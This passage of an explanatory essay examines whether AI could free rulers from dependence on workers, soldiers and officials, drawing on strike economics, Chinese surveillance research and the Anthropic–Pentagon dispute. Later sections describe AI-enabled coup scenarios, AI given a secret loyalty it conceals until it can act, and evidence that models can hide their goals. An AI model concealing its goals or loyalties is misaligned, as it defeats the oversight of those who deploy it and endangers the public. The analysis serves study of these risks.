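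Some writers on AI take the analogy with rentier states too far. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and say most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oil income makes it easier for rulers to neglect their people, but some choose not to.

### Rights that outlast the need for them

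Norway is the best example of a rich democracy funded by natural resources. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country ranks near the top of the world for human development. Drago and Laine credit its institutions. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, long before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not.

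One objection to the whole argument is that voting rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. Pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, yet governments spend heavily on them and hesitate to cut their benefits because they vote. If most adults stopped working, they might keep their influence in the same way.

Neither example fully tests what would happen if a government could do without nearly all its citizens' labour and taxes. Pensioners live in countries that still depend on millions of other people's work, and only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil. No modern democracy has yet had a government that could do without its citizens to that extent. Drago and Laine write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when a government's sources of revenue look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo than like the average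 rich country's. This warning sign is a weak guide to how a government will treat its people, because Norway and the Congo treat theirs very differently.

Drago and Laine accept that institutions have a lot of inertia, but they think incentives prevail over it in the long run. One of their examples comes from a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite of warriors in chariots. Iron later made it possible to arm many more men, and power spread more widely. The example shows that technology can change who holds power, but those changes took centuries and happened in societies without universal suffrage or written constitutions.

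*When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that otherwise accepts the AI argument, ranks institutional inertia as the most likely reason the argument might be wrong. It also calls a democracy that survives mostly out of habit "a fragile arrangement", which seems right. Voting rights could protect people for a long time, but a leader who tried to remove them would face less resistance if nobody's work mattered. Gradual automation would at least give voters time to get new protections into law while they still had economic leverage.

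### How far AI has replaced people's work and taxes

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60%, roughly where it has been for more than a century. A narrower measure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits, has fallen from a peak of about 58% of US gross domestic income around 1970 to roughly 50%.

The narrower measure is lower partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn. Its decline began decades before today's AI systems existed, so the decline does not show that AI has replaced workers. Even by this measure, about half of national income still goes to people for their work.

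Automation does not guarantee government revenue. Company taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, so a government that lost most of its wage tax revenue would have to collect far more from the companies that make or use AI. Irwin and colleagues warn that these multinational companies can avoid tax by moving their software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. They propose that governments collect a surcharge on AI use where customers use the systems.

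If such taxes fail, workers could lose their leverage and the government its income at the same time. That would be a disaster for the public, but it would also leave the ruler weaker than the argument assumes. If the taxes succeed, the government will depend on a few AI companies instead of millions of taxpayers. Those companies could bargain with it much as business owners do now, perhaps more effectively because there would be fewer of them. Some of the leverage ordinary people lose would pass to these companies and their owners.

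Forecasts of when machines could do nearly all work vary widely. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems start to improve themselves in 2027 and general-purpose robots follow very quickly. Drago and Laine expect a slower change, held back by robotics. They quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who put the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that how quickly people and organisations adopt AI will determine how quickly it has effects.

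Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. An AI system could equal the best lawyers and engineers years before robots replaced dockworkers, and the argument about leverage depends on replacing manual workers too. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under human-level AI as a tail risk, meaning a severe outcome that is not the most likely one.

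### What a strike would cost

A simple calculation shows how automation could weaken a strike. As an illustration, let *s* be the share of output that goes to workers as pay and *q* the fraction of workers who strike. If workers earn roughly what they add to output, and nobody replaces the strikers, then:

direct loss of output ≈ *s* × *q*

If 30% of workers strike when *s* is 60%, output falls by about 18%, which few governments could ignore for long. If automation has cut *s* to 5%, the same strike reduces output by only 1.5%, and the government could probably wait it out.

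The formula assumes that the rest of the economy carries on without the strikers. If every product instead needs some human work in a fixed proportion, because people still do a few tasks that machines cannot, a 30% cut in that work would reduce output by 30%. This is twenty times the first estimate, even though wages are still only 5% of output. For example, the technicians who repair a power grid may earn a tiny part of national income, but factories and data centres would stop if the grid failed.

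Labour's share of income is therefore a poor measure of workers' leverage, and it can also overstate that leverage. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* considers a world where automation leaves plenty of jobs in which customers want a human being, such as live performance, personal training and craft brewing. People in those jobs might earn a large share of national income, but a strike by podcasters, for example, would not threaten anyone in power. The essay contrasts them with French workers outside the service sector, who account for about a fifth of the economy but can still paralyse the country.

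Some work of this kind is harder to do without. The same list of surviving jobs includes nursing, and the hospital strike in Hong Kong put pressure on the government. A strike's leverage depends on how much damage it does before the government can replace the strikers. AI would shorten that delay, because a company can copy a trained system at once, while training a nurse or an engineer takes years. A government worried about strikes would also have reason to first automate the jobs where strikes do the most damage.

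Even if a few workers remained indispensable, they would give the public less power than a general strike does. Large numbers of participants helped the campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan studied, but if ten thousand technicians were the only people who could stop the economy by striking, everyone else would depend on those technicians taking their side. The government could try to win the technicians over with higher pay, or send soldiers and police to force them back to work.

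## Whether AI can replace soldiers, police and officials who might refuse orders

A government that sends troops to break a strike depends on them to obey. Defections by such troops are central to Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation of why campaigns succeed, so it matters whether AI could replace them. AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on people by carrying out orders they would refuse, using surveillance to find organisers before a crowd forms, or doing the work of officials who walk out. Each of these needs different technology, and governments have got much further with surveillance than with replacing soldiers or ministries.

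### Machines in place of soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways a human security force restrains a government. If the government antagonises its soldiers and police, or does too much harm to the communities they come from, they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units. Both restraints helped bring down Marcos in the Philippines.

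Rulers can weaken these restraints without AI, as Bahrain's monarchy did by recruiting abroad, but foreign recruits still want pay and can still mutiny. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI that had no interests of its own and was loyal only to him would not need to win over supporters to seize power. He could later replace even the allies who had helped him.

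Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI to be this loyal by default, because there would be pressure to make military systems follow the law. They describe a scenario in which it could still happen. During a crisis with a rival power, a country rushes to buy robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

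A plotter might not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. But controlling a hostile population is a much larger task than seizing a capital. The scenario also requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas like strategy and cyber offence, along with robots that can do everything a soldier does. Forethought says this is far beyond the AI of 2025.

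The US military's known uses of AI by early 2026 were mostly desk work. Anthropic, an American AI company, had put its model Claude on the government's classified networks. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by the company's chief executive, lists uses including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei noted that partially autonomous weapons were in use in Ukraine, but wrote that the leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He was defending a refusal to supply AI for such weapons, so his assessment is not neutral, though a company rarely gains by criticizing its own product.

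A ruler also needs more than weapons that work reliably on a battlefield. A drone can kill people in a square, but a government facing a mass movement usually wants to clear the streets and imprison the organisers, and somebody has to search houses, make arrests and guard the prisoners. A ruler willing to kill on a large scale could skip much of this work, but mass killings of nonviolent campaigners have become rarer, which suggests that most rulers prefer to avoid them.

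Partial automation could still make crowds less likely to cause defections. An operator watching a screen many miles away is less likely than the Belgrade police of 2000 to recognise anyone in the crowd, and is in no danger from it if he obeys orders.

### Surveillance before a crowd forms

If the police can find organisers early enough, soldiers may never face a crowd. The best evidence on whether AI helps with this comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. It compared 344 prefectures, the administrative level below the province, quarter by quarter.

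Police forces bought more AI after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest led police to increase their purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because places with more unrest buy more AI, a simple comparison between places could make the technology look useless or even harmful, even if it works.

The researchers got round this by using the weather. Unrest is more likely under some local conditions than others, especially on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in China, and no police force controls the weather. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it where the police had already bought more AI. In their simplest model, with everything measured in standard deviations:

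effect of favourable weather on unrest ≈ 0.92 − 0.23 × *a*

Here *a* is how far the prefecture's stock of police AI is above the average. The effect is 0.92 at the average stock and 0.69, a quarter lower, at one standard deviation above it. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in the combined stock of AI and cameras cut the effect by more than half, though cameras alone made no detectable difference.

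Prefectures that buy a lot of AI might be better governed. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at facial-recognition AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no comparable effect on unrest. This makes it more likely that police use of the technology was responsible, although the purchases were not random. The estimate is also imprecise, since the simplest model is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a halving.

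The study is weaker evidence about campaigns to remove a government, because only about a quarter of the episodes were protests and most of the unrest was local. The other episodes were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. A tool that dampens a dispute over unpaid wages might fail against a national movement, or it might stop one from starting. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

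Events after the study's period show that surveillance on this scale does not make protest impossible. In November 2022, after a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi, people in Shanghai, Beijing and other Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions, and a few called for Xi Jinping to step down. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though it was also under pressure from the cost of the policy and the spread of the virus. Police tracked down some of the protesters afterwards, and surveillance made it harder for those who had taken part to organise again.

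AI has also become better at combining information that governments already hold or can buy. Amodei points out that US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these into a picture of any person's life, automatically and at huge scale. This removes a practical limit that older police states faced, since they needed many informers and clerks to compile such information on a fraction of the population.

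Success rates do not measure how well early detection works, because Chenoweth's data exclude campaigns that the police prevent. The number of campaigns is a better guide. It reached a record in the 2010s, so surveillance had not suppressed mass movements worldwide by then, though it may have done so in the best-equipped autocracies.

Surveillance still needs staff. Chinese police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. The software saved some labour but created work for analysts, and officers still had to make arrests.

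### When officials walk out

Civil servants can bring down a government that the army has failed to stop. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior officials refused to work for him, the central bank would not release money and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp fled within days.

Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems would appeal to a ruler because, if they remain under control, they do not take bribes, build up independent power or resist orders out of personal conviction. Forethought imagines a popular president who installs AI across the executive branch with only minimal checks that its actions are legal. Officials resign in protest, but this has no effect because AI systems can replace them.

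Much of a ministry's work is reading, writing and deciding, which suits AI better than guarding a prison does. AI would not have to do this work very well, because in an emergency a government mainly needs to keep salaries, fuel and orders moving. If AI could manage that, movements that fail to win over the army would lose one way to win.

Using AI to draft documents is still far from using it to run a tax office without staff. To keep the office running through a walkout, a government would have to connect the AI systems to its records and payments beforehand and give them authority to act. It would need help from the officials it planned to replace, because they know how the work is done in practice. Those officials could slow the project down or demand legal safeguards, but only if they recognised the danger in time, and most would probably see the project as an ordinary efficiency drive.

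### Engineers and AI companies as new pillars

Automation reduces the number of people who can defect, but not to zero. A government that relies on AI needs engineers to maintain it, operators to direct it and, in most cases, a company to supply it. These people would become new pillars of support. Each would matter more than an ordinary soldier, but a ruler could vet a few hundred operators far more carefully than a conscript army.

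In 2026, the AI supplier Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the department insisted on "any lawful use". It threatened to label the company a risk to the military supply chain and to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it remove its safeguards. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

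The department carried out the first threat. Amodei (2026) confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic had received the designation on 4 March, and the company sued. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the original designation, two to one.

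Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect, so the courts had not settled how far a government may punish a company for such a refusal.

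The Pentagon still had AI after the refusal. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). In October, he ruled out the company's return and said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

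A single supplier therefore has little leverage when competitors will take the work, just as a striker has little when others will do the job. But the Pentagon needed about six months to move most of its classified work, whereas the decisive phase of the uprising against Marcos lasted four days. A company that cut off its systems during a crisis like that could do far more damage than one that announced its limits in advance. Anthropic instead offered to help the Pentagon switch to another provider and said it had never objected to a particular military operation.

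Governments can guard against suddenly losing access to AI models by running them on their own computers, or by using models that developers have published for anyone to download. They would still need electricity, chips and skilled staff, but no company could withdraw the model.

AI companies' employees may be more willing to refuse than the companies themselves. The companies compete for a small number of researchers, so a walkout would hurt them, but managers have reasons to discourage one. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff who might approve of one military action and object to another that "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a partial transcript seen by CNBC and quoted by Techdirt.

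In China, companies have had good commercial reasons to keep working with the police. Beraja and colleagues found that facial-recognition firms developed about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, in the two years after winning their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Firms that grow this way are unlikely to defect, at least while the government looks secure. But many business owners in Manila turned against Marcos even though they had done well under him.

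### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could also try to build the refusal into the machines. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that armies buy from several suppliers, and that no single person control enough military AI to seize power. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but thinks some would be harder to remove, such as terms of use that the supplier enforces technically. It also thinks a leader who sees no easy way to seize power may never try.

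The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a bad sign for this proposal. The appeals court accepted that built-in restrictions could make a model unreliable for military work, and a defence ministry that agrees will prefer systems without those restrictions.

Even an AI that always obeyed the law would provide only part of the restraint that human soldiers do. Rulers can write laws that suit them, as Marcos did when he governed for years under martial law. The Serbian police who held their fire worried about hitting people they knew, and a legal order to shoot would not have removed that worry. To reproduce their restraint, developers would have to train AI to refuse some lawful orders, which governments would be even less likely to accept.

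Soldiers decide separately whether to refuse an order, and one unit's hesitation can spread to the next, whereas copies of one AI model will tend to respond alike. A well-designed safeguard could therefore stop an entire force, and removing it could make the entire force obedient. Protesters in the street would have little influence on either outcome. Developers and officials would make the important decisions earlier, when training the system and agreeing the contract, and most of the public would not see them.

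Inspecting an AI system may not reveal what it will do. Forethought warns that developers could give AI a secret loyalty, which it would conceal until it had a chance to act. Researchers have already shown on a small scale that models can hide their goals in this way. Rulers have as much reason to worry about this as the public does, because the AI in their armies might be secretly loyal to the head of the company that built it.

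Hacking is a similar danger. Someone with powerful enough AI could take over an army's deployed robots, and an attack on a shared system could disable many machines at once. Automation would therefore expose a ruler to risks that a human army does not pose. But ordinary people would regain little power, because the attackers best able to exploit these weaknesses are foreign governments, AI companies and rivals inside the regime.

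### Chenoweth on AI and movements

Chenoweth has treated AI mainly as a technology that governments have adopted faster than their opponents. In December 2024 the Nonviolent Action Lab brought together activists, social scientists and technologists to discuss how movements could catch up. In a 2025 report on the workshop, Chenoweth argues that democracy movements have declined at least partly because autocrats can monopolise the benefits of new technologies, and warns that movements' slow adoption of AI may be widening the gap.

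The participants suggested that movements could use AI to map a ruler's pillars of support, rehearse how opponents might respond to a tactic, detect fake accounts and follow police movements during a march. Small models that run without an internet connection could keep working through a shutdown. Most of these were proposals, but one participant described a case from Russia's 2018 elections. Activists used an algorithm to scan millions of hours of footage from polling stations, comparing how many people came in with how many voted, and identified likely ballot-stuffing. The government then stopped releasing the election footage that the method depended on.

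In a postscript to *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop*, Chenoweth wrote that "people power is about people" and always will be. They recalled that early hopes for the internet and social media had proved too optimistic, and noted that the most advanced AI belongs to very rich and lightly regulated companies whose motives may conflict with those of democracy movements. The remark about people describes who makes up movements, but it does not establish that rulers will continue to need those people, which is the point in dispute.

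The Lab held a second workshop in December 2025. Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026), in *AI for Democracy Movements*, report that events had made some of the participants' beliefs from the year before outdated. Most now thought that rejecting AI outright would put movements at a disadvantage, because authoritarian governments were already benefiting from it in surveillance and disinformation. They wanted organisers to use AI for laborious tasks such as sorting information and drafting messages, while people kept control of strategy.

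They also agreed that AI could not replace personal relationships, and some feared that relying on it would weaken them. Movements with deep roots in their communities find it easier to mobilise people and are more likely to succeed. Those ties also help produce defections. If power shifts to drone operators and data-centre engineers, movements will need similar ties to this much smaller group.
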